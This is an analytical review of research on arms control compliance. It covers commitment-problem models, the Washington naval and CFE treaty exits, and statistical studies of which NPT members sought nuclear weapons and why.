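Critics of qualitative comparative analysis have long worried that it finds patterns in random data. Gibson and Vann (2016), in *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested this by running the method on about 2.5 million simulated data sets with no real pattern. Each additional case required per row cut the odds of a false result by about half. A stricter consistency threshold also helped, but much less when nearly all the cases had the same outcome. Researchers usually require two or three cases per row, but Lippert accepted rows with one.

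*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller, 2015) proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times to see how often chance alone produces a result as strong as the one observed. Braumoeller reanalysed a study of the Arab Spring protests and found that even very strong results could plausibly be due to chance.

Lippert's scores allow a rough version of this test. If the 22 success scores were shuffled at random among the agreements, the row with the London, Anglo-German, INF and CFE treaties would reach 0.75 for failure in only about 2 percent of shuffles. But the table has nine occupied rows, two of which contain a single agreement, so more than half of the shuffles would produce a path to failure somewhere in the table.

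The 2 percent figure is more relevant if the theory came first, and Lippert did have theoretical reasons to expect national limits between great powers to fail. But he also had to judge how successful the INF and CFE treaties were, and the test assumes those judgements are correct. The finding is a plausible warning about national limits between great powers, but the evidence is too weak to forecast how often they fail.

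### What happened to military spending?

*Arms control agreements*, an older statistical thesis from the University of Rochester, covers a much longer period, from 1816 to 1987. It compares military spending and serious international disputes before and after treaties, and separates treaties that limit weapons from those that set humanitarian rules for war. Spending was restrained for about three years after both kinds of treaty, then military buildups resumed. *Military Buildups and Arms-Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1994) used data up to 1992 and also found that arms limits did not lower spending beyond the short run.

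This result suggests that agreements have seldom slowed military competition as a whole for long, even when the parties kept to the specific limits. A government can respect a cap on battleships and spend the savings on aircraft, so the result does not mean that states usually broke their agreements after three years.

The treaties may not have caused even the three years of restraint, which look like another selection effect. In the thesis, spending was already falling shortly before states signed treaties limiting weapons, and Koubi found that such agreements tended to come when buildups were slowing.

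Koubi also found that international conflict became significantly less frequent after agreements. That fits Lippert's view that arms control can help keep the peace. But the thesis found that treaties limiting weapons tended to follow periods of low tension as well as precede them, so better relations may have produced both the treaties and the peace.

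## Do shifts in power lead states to defect?

Lippert attributed the poor record of national limits to caps that stay fixed while the balance of forces changes. Theorists of war have explained why better drafting may not solve this problem. A treaty gives each side a share that reflects its strength at signing. If one side then grows stronger, it will want more, and it can't credibly promise in advance not to demand it. The other side can foresee this and may prefer to act while it is still ahead. Both would prefer some bargain to a fight, but nothing binds the rising state to that bargain, so they face a commitment problem even if neither is cheating.

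### A bargain that stops working

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models two states that divide a benefit, such as the income from a territory, in each period. Either state can instead go to war, which destroys part of the benefit but gives the winner all that remains from then on.

Suppose that two states are dividing benefits worth 100, that war would destroy 20 percent of them, and that State A has a 40 percent chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 to A and 0.6 × 80 = 48 to State B, so any division that gives A between 32 and 52 is better for both than war. Suppose they sign a treaty that gives A 40 and B 60. The table shows what happens as A grows stronger.

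| A's chance of winning | Value of fighting to A | Value of fighting to B | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (at signing) | 32 | 48 | 32 to 52 |
| 60% | 48 | 32 | 48 to 68 |
| 70% | 56 | 24 | 56 to 76 |

Once A's chance of winning reaches 60 percent, A is no longer satisfied with 40. This need not lead to war, because B would rather give A 48 and keep 52 than fight for 32. But the original treaty will collapse unless the two sides revise it.

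At 70 percent the danger moves to an earlier date. B can foresee that it will end up with 44, which is less than the 48 it could expect from fighting before A grows. Even if A handed over all the benefits until then, B would do better to fight at once, provided it values each period at more than about 93 percent of the one before. For very patient states, Powell's general condition for this is

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

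where *Δ* is the rise in A's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. With *d* at 20 percent, the rise has to exceed 25 percentage points. The two states in this model have complete information about each other, so more inspection would not help them.

An arms treaty is more fragile than this because the alternative usually wastes less than war. If the alternative were an arms race that wasted 5 percent and left each side with a share in proportion to its strength, A would want to leave once its strength passed 42 percent. The treaty would last longer if it had given A slightly more than its strength justified at the start. If the alternative were war, a 50 percent share would have satisfied A until its chance of winning passed 62 percent.

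In arms treaties, states also bargain over the sources of their own power. Powell discusses a similar problem with territory such as the Golan Heights, where a state that cedes land is weaker in the next negotiation. Such bargaining can continue peacefully if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a single concession that shifts it abruptly can lead to war. This is a reason to disarm in stages.

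### Growing stronger within the rules, and arming in secret

In Powell's example, the states don't choose the shift in power. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms are useful even if neither state attacks, because they influence how the two settle their disputes. The states can cooperate by limiting military competition, but only as far as what Fearon calls the "war constraint" allows. Some limits may therefore be too strict to last, even when neither state's economy outgrows the other's.

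Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm. If a rival can see the decision perfectly, it can deter the build-up by threatening to attack before the build-up is complete. If it can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this pattern, since the suspected weapons programmes were no longer running.

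Monitoring can therefore help with secret arming by exposing it, but it helps much less with shifts in power that break no rule. The CFE Treaty, for example, did not cover stealth aircraft or precision-guided munitions, because few people understood in 1990 how effective they would be. It also left out navies, at NATO's insistence. A party could have gained a large advantage in any of these areas without committing a violation for inspectors to report.

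### Do treaties really freeze the balance?

Lippert and Jordan Becker (2025) tested the first step of the theory, that treaties lock in the balance of power at the time of signing. They examined whether the stronger side accepted a loss of relative strength when it signed each of 29 European agreements on conventional forces from 1919 to 2015. Where an agreement set numerical limits, they compared the ratio of forces before and after. For the rest, they used a standard index of national capabilities. They expected the stronger side to accept a loss if it was short of resources and also saw either the wider world as stable or the existing balance as dangerous.

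Of the 29 agreements, 22 left the balance of power unchanged. Seven changed it, though none made the stronger side the weaker one. A shortage of resources seems to have made the stronger side more likely to give ground. It did so in five of the nine agreements it signed while short of resources, but in only two of the other 20. The theory as a whole was less successful. It correctly predicted the outcome of 23 agreements, only one more than guessing "no change" every time.

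The results support the idea that rivals usually sign treaties that preserve the existing balance between them, which leaves a rising state little room to grow. The study covers treaties only up to signature, so it can't show whether they fail when the balance shifts. Three of the seven exceptions provide limited evidence on that question. Britain accepted parity with the United States in the Washington naval treaty, the Soviet Union gave up its lead in missiles under the INF Treaty, and the Warsaw Pact gave up its lead in heavy weapons under the CFE Treaty. All three treaties ended after a party withdrew, but a party from the side that had made the concession withdrew only from the CFE Treaty.

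Another exception was Britain's attempt to adjust to a rising Germany. The historian Maiolo describes a classic account in which the stability of the 1920s rested on Germany's temporary weakness. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have a fleet 35 percent the size of Britain's, up from 14 percent. Powell's model would predict a concession like this, but the concession did not satisfy Germany for long.

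A state that is losing ground may also have a reason to leave. Schofield (2000), in *Arms control failure and the balance of power*, argues that arms control can undermine states' ability to join forces or arm against a state that is becoming too strong. The balance of power restrains states because they can't be sure which third parties would intervene, while arms control depends on certainty about what others will do. Schofield therefore expects arms control to matter more when two powers dominate, and warns that a successful agreement can sometimes make war more likely. The argument is mainly about war, but it implies that a threatened state may have to choose between its treaty obligations and its defence.

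### Japan asks for equality

By 1934 Japan wanted parity instead of the six-to-ten ratio it had accepted in 1922. That November its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, announced that Japan would give notice to terminate the treaty and wanted a common upper limit for all navies, according to Papers Past's *No Ratios*, a contemporary press report. Japan gave formal notice on 29 December, with a note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, calling for an end to ratios and for the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels". It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Saito also offered to scrap half of Japan's navy in return for a common limit, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*.

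The American secretary of state replied that nations were entitled to equal security, but that this did not mean equal armaments, because their defensive needs differed (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

Japan is an ambiguous case for Powell's theory. It was gaining territory, having occupied Manchuria in 1931 and begun extending its control in northern China, but it was much poorer than its rivals. III Publishing, summarising Hull's account, reports that Japan would have found it hard to keep up financially if the United States expanded its navy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were convinced that they would win a naval race. If they were right, Japan was discarding limits on two stronger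 competitors. The theory could still explain this if Japan expected to fall behind and acted while it could. But if the theory can attribute the same exit to either growing strength or approaching weakness, it would not have been much help in 1930 in predicting whether Japan would leave.

The treaty's terms better explain when Japan gave notice. Under Article 23, the treaty could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, and only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on that date.

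### Russia's slow exit from the CFE Treaty

The CFE Treaty set equal limits on the heavy weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. It was unpopular in Moscow because it reduced the Soviet advantage in those weapons, according to Chronicle.lu's *Russia Formally Withdraws from Key Post-Cold War European Armed Forces Treaty*. The parties still destroyed more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, Rosa Hernández reported in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty* (2023).

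The balance that the treaty described soon disappeared. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and its former members began joining NATO in 1999. That year the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the limits on blocs with limits on individual countries. NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova, so it never took effect. Lippert cites the arms control scholar Wolfgang Zellner, who observed that NATO linked its first round of enlargement to arms control but not its second.

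Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015. Its withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, during the war in Ukraine. The German broadcaster DW reported that the Russian foreign ministry blamed the United States and NATO enlargement, and complained that the original treaty had "lost touch with reality". NATO's members then suspended the treaty because they would not keep complying while Russia did not, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023).

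This is a better case for the theory than Japan's, because the shift in power was obvious and Russia complained about it. But observers disagree about whether weakness or strength turned Russia away from arms control. Lippert thinks the balance had become unfavourable to Russia, and that Russia would have been much less motivated to invade Ukraine if the balance had been more to its liking. ECFR's *Under the gun* argues that Russia will not take arms control seriously as long as it has a military advantage on its western flank, and recommends that Europe rearm. Both claims can be true, since NATO as a whole may be stronger than Russia while its forces near the Russian border are weaker than Russia's. But they lead to opposite advice about how to bring Russia back to an agreement.

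The timing is also hard to explain. Russia suspended the treaty eight years after NATO began to enlarge and three years after the large second round of 2004. It withdrew 16 years after the suspension.

### The shift that did not end START

Large, rapid shifts in power do not reliably end arms treaties. Moscow and Washington signed START in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States could have held out for better terms, or Russia could have left before it weakened further, but the two governments completed the reductions in 2001 and went on to sign other agreements. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes agreements to cap and then reduce strategic forces as relatively easy to reach once the ideological conflict had ended.

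Part of the explanation may be that Russia could not afford its old arsenal, and START at least limited American forces while Russia's shrank. This fits Lippert and Becker's finding about resources. The United States did use its new freedom to leave a different treaty, the ABM Treaty, so that it could build a limited missile defence. The shift in power, together with what the United States wanted to build, therefore partly explains which treaty it abandoned.

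The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues for a simpler explanation, that political hostility blocks arms control and agreements become possible when it eases. This accounts well for START. It also fits Japan, whose relations with the United States had soured over China. An American telegram from late December 1934, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described Japan's exit from the naval treaty as a legal right and its violation of the Nine Power Treaty, a separate agreement on China, as its real offence.

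However, hostility and power are hard to separate. NATO enlargement, for example, changed the balance of power and also angered Russia. *Hedging for Better Bets* models both factors. A declining state does not know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own, but it can contain the rising state in limited ways and learn from how that state behaves. In this model, even a large shift in power leads to preventive war only when the declining state knows that their aims are incompatible.

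### Prediction or hindsight?

Most models of the commitment problem assume that states can foresee shifts in power. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than earlier models predicted. If states can only guess when power will shift, researchers are unlikely to predict the year a treaty will fail.

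A proper test would measure the balance of power between treaty partners every year and check whether defections follow large shifts more often than small ones. It would have to include all the years in which power shifted and no state left. The histories of Japan and the CFE Treaty are well known because they ended in withdrawal, so they can't provide this test.

For now, shifts in power are more useful for identifying treaties at risk than for predicting when they will end. An observer in 1999 could reasonably have expected Russia to resent the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set equal limits for two blocs when one of them no longer existed. But the observer could not have used the theory to predict that Russia would suspend its participation in 2007 and withdraw in 2023.

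## Which members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sought nuclear weapons, and why?

The naval treaties and the CFE Treaty involved few countries and each collapsed only once, so they can't show how often states keep an arms agreement under pressure. The NPT provides better evidence because it has far more members and researchers can compare those that sought weapons with those that did not.

### The nine members

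In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2013), Kaplow counts 16 states, besides the five recognised nuclear powers, that have had an active nuclear weapons programme since the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nine were members for at least part of their programme. The other seven, including India, Pakistan and Israel, ran their programmes outside the treaty. Kaplow counts only a weapons programme as a violation, and ignores lapses such as a late safeguards agreement.

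| Member | Joined | Weapons programme | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1970 | 1960s and 1970s | Stopped under American pressure |
| South Korea | 1975 | 1970s | Stopped under American pressure |
| Iran | 1970 | 1970s, and again from the 1980s | No weapon |
| Iraq | 1969 | From the 1970s | War and inspectors destroyed it after 1990 |
| Libya | 1975 | 1970 to 2003 | Disclosed and dismantled it |
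| Romania | 1970 | 1980s | Abandoned it |
| Yugoslavia | 1970 | 1980s | Abandoned it |
| North Korea | 1985 | From the 1980s | Left the treaty in 2003, tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria | 1969 | 2001 to 2007 | Israel bombed its reactor |

Iraq hid its programme from inspectors who visited regularly. Safeguards at the time let the IAEA check the facilities and material a state had declared, and Iraq did some of its secret work next to inspected buildings. Outsiders learned how far the programme had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, available from 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but members do not have to accept it.

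Inspectors found evidence of cheating in North Korea (Peh and Park, 2026, *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*). This evidence led to action at the United Nations and to the Agreed Framework of 1994, a deal with the United States that contained the crisis for some years. North Korea still left the treaty and built the bomb. Peh and Park argue that the treaty did its job, because neither it nor the IAEA has the power to enforce compliance. That is a reasonable defence of the inspectors, but it will not reassure a government that joined the treaty to have fewer nuclear-armed neighbours.

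Inspectors did not uncover the Libyan or Syrian programmes. Libya disclosed its own in 2003. Syria began building a reactor in 2001, and the reactor's existence became public after Israel destroyed it in a 2007 airstrike.

Iran is the hardest of the nine to classify. It has always denied wanting a weapon. The IAEA's board first found it in breach of its safeguards agreement in 2005. In 2015 Iran accepted closer inspection and limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left that deal in 2018. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States bombed three of them later that month, and in July Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors later returned to some sites, but by November 2025 the agency could no longer verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran was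 still a member of the treaty then.

### Why the lists differ

Other researchers would list different countries. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) finds that 31 countries have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s, 16 launched one and ten acquired weapons. Kaplow also counts 16 programmes, but Bleek's 16 include the five recognised nuclear powers, which leaves 11 other countries over a longer period. At least five of the states on Kaplow's list therefore never launched a programme by Bleek's standard.

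Much of the disagreement is about when research becomes a programme. A government may pay for studies that would be useful for a bomb without having decided to build one. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a weapon into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes*, use only two, having a programme and possessing weapons. They date programmes by the decisions of national leaders, but when a programme is secret, there is often no clear evidence of when a leader decided. Their list did not include Libya, which Kaplow added after Libya's 2003 disclosure confirmed that it had a programme.

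End dates are just as uncertain. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, but Kaplow's chart, which runs to 2010, shows no end to it. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975, close to the time it gave up its programme, so moving the end date by a year or two can change whether it counts as a violator or as a state that gave up its programme before joining. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Potter (2010) reviews in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, holds that both South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes before joining. If she is right, Kaplow's count of violators falls from nine to seven.

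Kaplow reports similar results with Singh and Way's dates, which is reassuring. But the two lists share most of their famous cases and many historical sources, so they could also share mistakes.

### Motive and means

Two statistical studies set the pattern for most later ones. They assume that a state needs both a reason to want nuclear weapons and the ability to make them.

Singh and Way used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will move to the next stage of proliferation in a given year if it has not already done so. They associated proliferation with economic development, a threatening environment, a lack of great-power protection and weak integration into the world economy. In a 2007 article, Jo and Gartzke analysed the decision to start a weapons programme separately from success in building a weapon. They found that security threats and technical capability helped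 explain which states started programmes, while threats, economic strength and domestic politics helped explain which states built weapons.

These results are sensible but only moderately useful for identifying violators. Many rich, technically advanced countries with dangerous neighbours have never tried to build a bomb. In 1957 American intelligence listed ten leading candidates to acquire nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to have its first by about 1961. None of the three has any today. Potter takes this as evidence against the view that states seek nuclear weapons simply because the world is dangerous.

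The treaty may also affect its members' technical ability to build nuclear weapons. It promises them help with civilian nuclear energy, and the same skills and equipment can be useful for weapons. Potter reports that Jo and Gartzke found that the spread of technology offset the treaty's small restraining effect on its members.

Solingen puts more weight on domestic politics. She argues that leaders whose supporters gain from foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons because a programme would put those gains at risk, while leaders who depend on protected industries and nationalism have less to lose. Potter found that her argument fitted Ukraine's decision to give up the Soviet weapons on its territory, since Ukraine feared economic collapse and wanted foreign capital. It fitted Belarus much less well, since the leader there, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought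 the weapons immoral and unnecessary.

Statistical studies usually test this idea with trade figures. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, object that these figures do not show which coalition is in power. Their example is Park Chung-hee, who turned South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, when it still traded very little. But Park also ran South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. His economic strategy did not stop him from seeking nuclear weapons, though it may help explain why he gave up the programme.

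### Does one violation encourage another?

Kaplow adds that a member may seek nuclear weapons because other members have recently been caught violating the treaty. Giving up nuclear weapons is more attractive to a state if others give them up too. In 1962 the UN secretary-general asked governments under what conditions they would renounce the right to develop them, and most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did. Members cannot directly observe how many others are cheating, so Kaplow argues that they judge by how many violations have come to light recently. Each requires some minimum level of compliance from the others, and may start a weapons programme when it thinks compliance has fallen below that level.

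Kaplow's data cover each member in each year from 1968 to 2010, again excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. The outcome is whether the member had a weapons programme that year, and the main explanatory variable is the change in the number of violators over the previous three years. Kaplow used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of having a programme while holding the others constant.

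The table gives the results of his second model, which covers 5,530 country-years, with the two safeguards coefficients restated as the effect of a one-percentage-point change. "Reduced safeguards" are a lighter arrangement for states that say they have very little nuclear material. The IAEA made no routine inspections in these states and could not check whether they qualified.

| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds of a programme multiplied by |
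|---|---|---|
| One more violator than three years ago | 0.735 (0.125) | 2.1 |
| Full safeguards in force in one more percent of members | −0.360 (0.141) | 0.70 |
| Reduced safeguards in one more percent of members | 0.304 (0.129) | 1.35 |
| One more IAEA assistance project on the nuclear fuel cycle | 0.507 (0.104) | 1.7 |
| Armed conflict with another state in the past five years | 2.629 (1.486) | 14 |
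| Rival that has or seeks nuclear weapons | 1.240 (0.879) | 3.5 |
| Defence pact with a nuclear power | 2.793 (1.046) | 16 |

Neither recent conflict nor having a nuclear rival is a statistically significant predictor, because the standard errors are so large. Having a nuclear rival is a weaker predictor than one might expect, partly because many members that faced one, such as West Germany and Japan, never sought the bomb.

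When the number of violators rises by one, the odds that a member has a programme roughly double. For most members the risk is so small that doubling it hardly matters. But for a state that otherwise resembles the violators, Kaplow estimates that a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raises the probability of a programme by about 25 percentage points.

The main result may be circular, because the variable, as Kaplow describes it, seems to count every violator, including the state whose behaviour it is meant to explain. When Syria began its programme in 2001, that would have raised the number of violators by one and also appeared as a violation to be explained. The two would then move together even if no member paid attention to any other. The coefficient remained positive and significant when Kaplow counted only violations outside a state's own region. That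 version removes the problem, so it is better evidence for his theory than the main result.

It also helps address a rival explanation, that states react to a threatening neighbour rather than to the health of the treaty. Kaplow also argues against that explanation on the grounds that the trend in violations affects members much more than non-members. Membership is associated with an increase of more than 25 percentage points in the probability of seeking weapons when violations are rising, and a decrease of about 10 points when they are falling. This comparison is less convincing because only a member's programme adds to the count of violators, so the circularity could produce the same difference.

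The results on safeguards need more caution. They suggest that members are less likely to seek weapons when more of the membership accepts full inspection. Kaplow's explanation is that members are reassured when others are inspected. He points out that violations also tend to prompt tighter safeguards, so the true effect may be larger than the estimate. But the share of members under full safeguards is the same for every country in a given year, so the thousands of rows contain only 43 values of it, one for each year from 1968 to 2010. Anything else that changed over those decades, such as the end of the Cold War, could explain the result.

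Kaplow acknowledges that full and reduced safeguards also spread at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. In his second model, the two effects are large but nearly cancel out, so one more percentage point of each would lower the odds by only about 5 percent.

A further model lets the effect of the record depend on how much inspection there is. The coefficient for one more violator then becomes

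*effect* = −0.978 + 6.217 × *s*

where *s* is the share of members under full safeguards. At a share of 10 percent the effect is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At 40 percent it is 1.51, which means that one more violator multiplies the odds by 4.5. This fits Kaplow's theory, since a clean record means little if nobody is looking. It also implies that better inspection can do harm when the record is bad, because members learn about the cheating and believe what they learn.

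Japan illustrates the theory better than any of the violators. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Japanese commissions secretly studied the nuclear option into the early 1970s, and officials warned the United States that further tests by India or others could push Japan towards a bomb. Japan ratified the treaty in 1976. Another Japanese study, in 1994 and 1995, again advised against nuclear weapons, partly because they might damage the non-proliferation regime. By then South Africa had given up its arsenal and Argentina and Brazil had ended their programmes, and no country started a new programme in the 1990s. But Japan also had American protection throughout, and Kaplow notes that Japan concluded in the 1970s that this protection served it best.

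The published versions keep the main finding. Kaplow's 2022 article in the *Journal of Global Security Studies* again uses data from 1968 to 2010 and finds that members were more likely to seek weapons after more recent violations. His *Compliance* (2022), a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, makes the same argument with the Japanese case and further statistical tests. The data end in 2010, so neither work tests whether Iran's dispute with the IAEA, or the bombing of its nuclear sites, has made other members more likely to follow Iran.

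### Why would protected allies seek the bomb?

In Kaplow's data, the odds of having a nuclear weapons programme were 16 times as high for members that had a defence pact with a nuclear power. This is the largest number in his results, and it is strange because such a pact ought to make a state feel safer and reduce its need for nuclear weapons of its own. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) make this argument, and it agrees with what Singh and Way found. Kaplow included the variable only as a control and does not explain the result.

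A few countries probably account for much of this result. At least four of the nine violators had a defence treaty with a nuclear power while they were seeking weapons: South Korea and Taiwan with the United States, Romania with the Soviet Union, and North Korea with both the Soviet Union and China. So few cases provide little information, and the 95 percent confidence interval is therefore wide, from about 2 to about 127 times the odds.

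The pact may also be a sign that a country is in danger. South Korea had an American guarantee because North Korea had invaded it, and Taiwan had one because China threatened to. Kaplow controls for recent wars and nuclear rivals, but neither variable measures how likely a government thinks its neighbour is to invade. The coefficient for alliances will therefore include some of the effect of that danger.

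A yes-or-no variable also can't capture doubts about an ally. The United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971 and began its opening to China around the same time. South Korea and Taiwan both had reason to wonder whether the Americans would still fight for them, but their treaties remained in force, so the data show no change.

Kaplow studies only treaty members, which could create the pattern even if alliances do reduce the desire for weapons. The superpowers pressed their allies to join the NPT. A government that wanted the bomb could resist more easily and stay outside if it had no patron. Israel, which has never had a formal defence treaty with the United States, stayed outside. One that depended on a patron was more likely to sign and keep working in secret. Members would then include many of the protected states that wanted weapons but few of the unprotected ones.

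The coefficient is therefore a reason to doubt that alliances reliably prevent proliferation, but poor evidence that they cause it. Potter reports Solingen's finding that American and Soviet commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce nuclear weapons, and that Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil reversed course for reasons unrelated to security guarantees. Potter considers her evidence suggestive but not conclusive, and thinks the few relevant statistical studies broadly agree with her. Alliances can still help non-proliferation because the patron can threaten to leave. American pressure of this kind helped end the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

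### Which explanations survive a change of model?

By 2016, researchers had proposed more explanations for nuclear proliferation than there were cases of it. The political scientist Mark Bell ran three tests on 31 variables from the statistical literature, which Solingen and Malnight describe in their reply.

One was extreme bounds analysis, which reruns a model with many different sets of variables and checks whether a result keeps its sign and significance. Researchers who find that threats matter have usually tested them alongside one particular set of other variables. Kaplow's own models show why it is useful to try more. Recent conflict is not significant in his second model, but it is in his third, which adds a variable for type of government and drops 756 country-years that lack data on it.

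Bell also used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. This guards against a model that fits only the peculiarities of a few cases. His third method, random forests, builds many decision trees that repeatedly split the data, for instance first by wealth and then by whether a state has a nuclear rival. It can detect combinations that ordinary regression misses, such as wealth mattering only for states under threat.

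No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation across the three tests. Some variables were better at describing the cases used to build a model, but predictions for other cases were poor, and complicated models did little better than a very simple one.

Threats, wealth and technology may still matter. Bell himself stressed that a weak correlation does not prove that a variable has no effect. Threats may matter only as leaders perceive them, while the data cover armies and past wars. A cause may also work indirectly, or only in some countries. Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's criticisms and argue that careful comparison of individual countries can do better, although they concede that qualitative studies share some of the same weaknesses. Secrecy makes both statistical and qualitative studies harder.

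*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, which Kaplow published in 2024, offers another reason why prediction fails. Kaplow builds models from one period at a time and tests how well they predict other periods. He finds that the causes of proliferation have shifted over the nuclear age, as technology became easier to obtain and the treaty came into being. A model that fits the 1960s, when several industrial democracies were considering building a bomb, may therefore be misleading about the 2000s. But dividing the data by period leaves even fewer cases in each one.

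### How much can nine cases support?

Kaplow's second model estimates 14 coefficients, including six that track how long a state has gone without a programme or has been running one. Only nine of the countries it studies had a programme while they were members of the treaty, so two or three unusual countries can determine a coefficient.

Forecasts also look better than they are because weapons programmes are rare. A forecaster who said every year that no member would start one would have been right more than 99 percent of the time and would never have identified a violator. A much better model might correctly flag 80 percent of violators and wrongly flag only 5 percent of other members. If 4 of 185 members were seeking weapons, it would flag about 3 of them and 9 others, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. PNNL, a US government laboratory, had too few cases when it tried to build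 a forecasting model from data on more than 150 countries, and it based its initial version on expert judgement.

A single case can still refute a general claim. South Korea's programme shows that a nuclear ally's protection does not always stop a state from seeking the bomb, and Iraq's shows that a member can pass regular inspections while running a large secret programme. These conclusions don't depend on which variables a researcher includes in a statistical model. But the treaty has had far too few violators to estimate how much more likely a threatened or wealthy state is to cheat.

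## Do democracies keep arms agreements better than autocracies?

None of the nine NPT members that sought nuclear weapons was a democracy at the time. Some American strategists go much further, arguing from the history of cheating that arms control with hostile authoritarian states is bound to fail because such states cheat and democracies are slow to respond.

### The case against agreements with autocracies

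Colin Gray made the core of this argument in *House of Cards* (1992). He argued that countries arm because their political aims conflict, and that the same conflict stops them from accepting limits on the weapons they most want. On this view, arms control is easiest between countries that don't need it. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) gives an example: the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain and France. It would like to limit Russian and Chinese forces, but Trachtenberg thinks Russia and China are building up those forces to displace the United States, so they will not agree to any limit that matters.

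Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that the United States keeps to the letter of its treaties and often gives up programmes that would breach only their "spirit", while authoritarian governments exploit loopholes and break the rules when they become inconvenient. As an example of one-sided restraint, she points out that the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in the 1990s and has kept to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, even though the Senate rejected it. She also argues that democratic leaders are badly placed to respond to cheating. A president who has presented a treaty as an achievement does not want to tell voters that they are less safe than before, so officials play down violations, critics get a reputation as alarmists, and the cheat keeps its gains.

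Her account of leaders' incentives is plausible, but the history only partly supports it. Her list of violators begins with Germany, which she says was breaking the Treaty of Versailles the day it was signed. Germany had an elected government by then, and it remained a democracy through the 1920s while its army kept evading the limits. The United States also built aircraft carriers above the tonnage limit in the Washington naval treaty. Democracies do not always hesitate to respond when another party stops complying, either. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, the United States began withholding its own data within months.

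A more basic problem is that the main military rivals of the United States since 1945 have all been autocracies. Hostility and autocracy therefore occur together in nearly every case, and the list of violations can't show which of them led to the cheating. Gray's reasoning depends only on hostility, so if he is right, an agreement with a hostile democracy should fail too.

### What is supposed to bind a democracy?

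A democratic government that wants to cheat has to hide its programme from more people than an autocratic one does. Legislators can ask what the money is for, officials and scientists can talk to the press, courts may enforce a treaty that has become domestic law, and voters can remove the government. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012) reviews research on several of these ideas. Some scholars argue that openness makes it harder for military and scientific officials to build up a weapons programme in secret. Others credit mass protest with restraining nuclear programmes in Europe and Japan. But the public can also support nuclear weapons, which have often been popular in India, Pakistan and France.

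Germany had all these safeguards in the 1920s, and the cheating continued. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was secretly cooperating with the Soviet Union. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced the arrangement in parliament, and the cabinet lost a vote of confidence the next day. The cooperation still lasted until 1933. In 1931 a German court convicted Carl von Ossietzky, an editor, for publishing an article that exposed secret rearmament.

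If the safeguards work, they will also affect which treaties democracies join. A leader who expects serious consequences for breaking a promise will avoid promises that may be hard to keep, so a good democratic record would partly be another selection effect. Democracies do seem to be selective. According to a summary by the Peace Research Center Prague, a study by Tobias Risse finds that they support conventional arms control whoever proposes it, but support nuclear arms control only when democracies lead it.

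The NPT record fits this pattern. India and Israel, both democracies that wanted nuclear weapons, stayed outside the treaty. The nine violators, all autocracies, joined it and ran weapons programmes anyway. This could be chance, because autocracies made up most of the membership in the 1970s and 1980s. If their share was 70 percent and type of government made no difference, all nine violators would be autocracies about 4 percent of the time. Democracy may therefore affect whether a state that wants the bomb signs the treaty, even if it has little effect on whether the state wants it.

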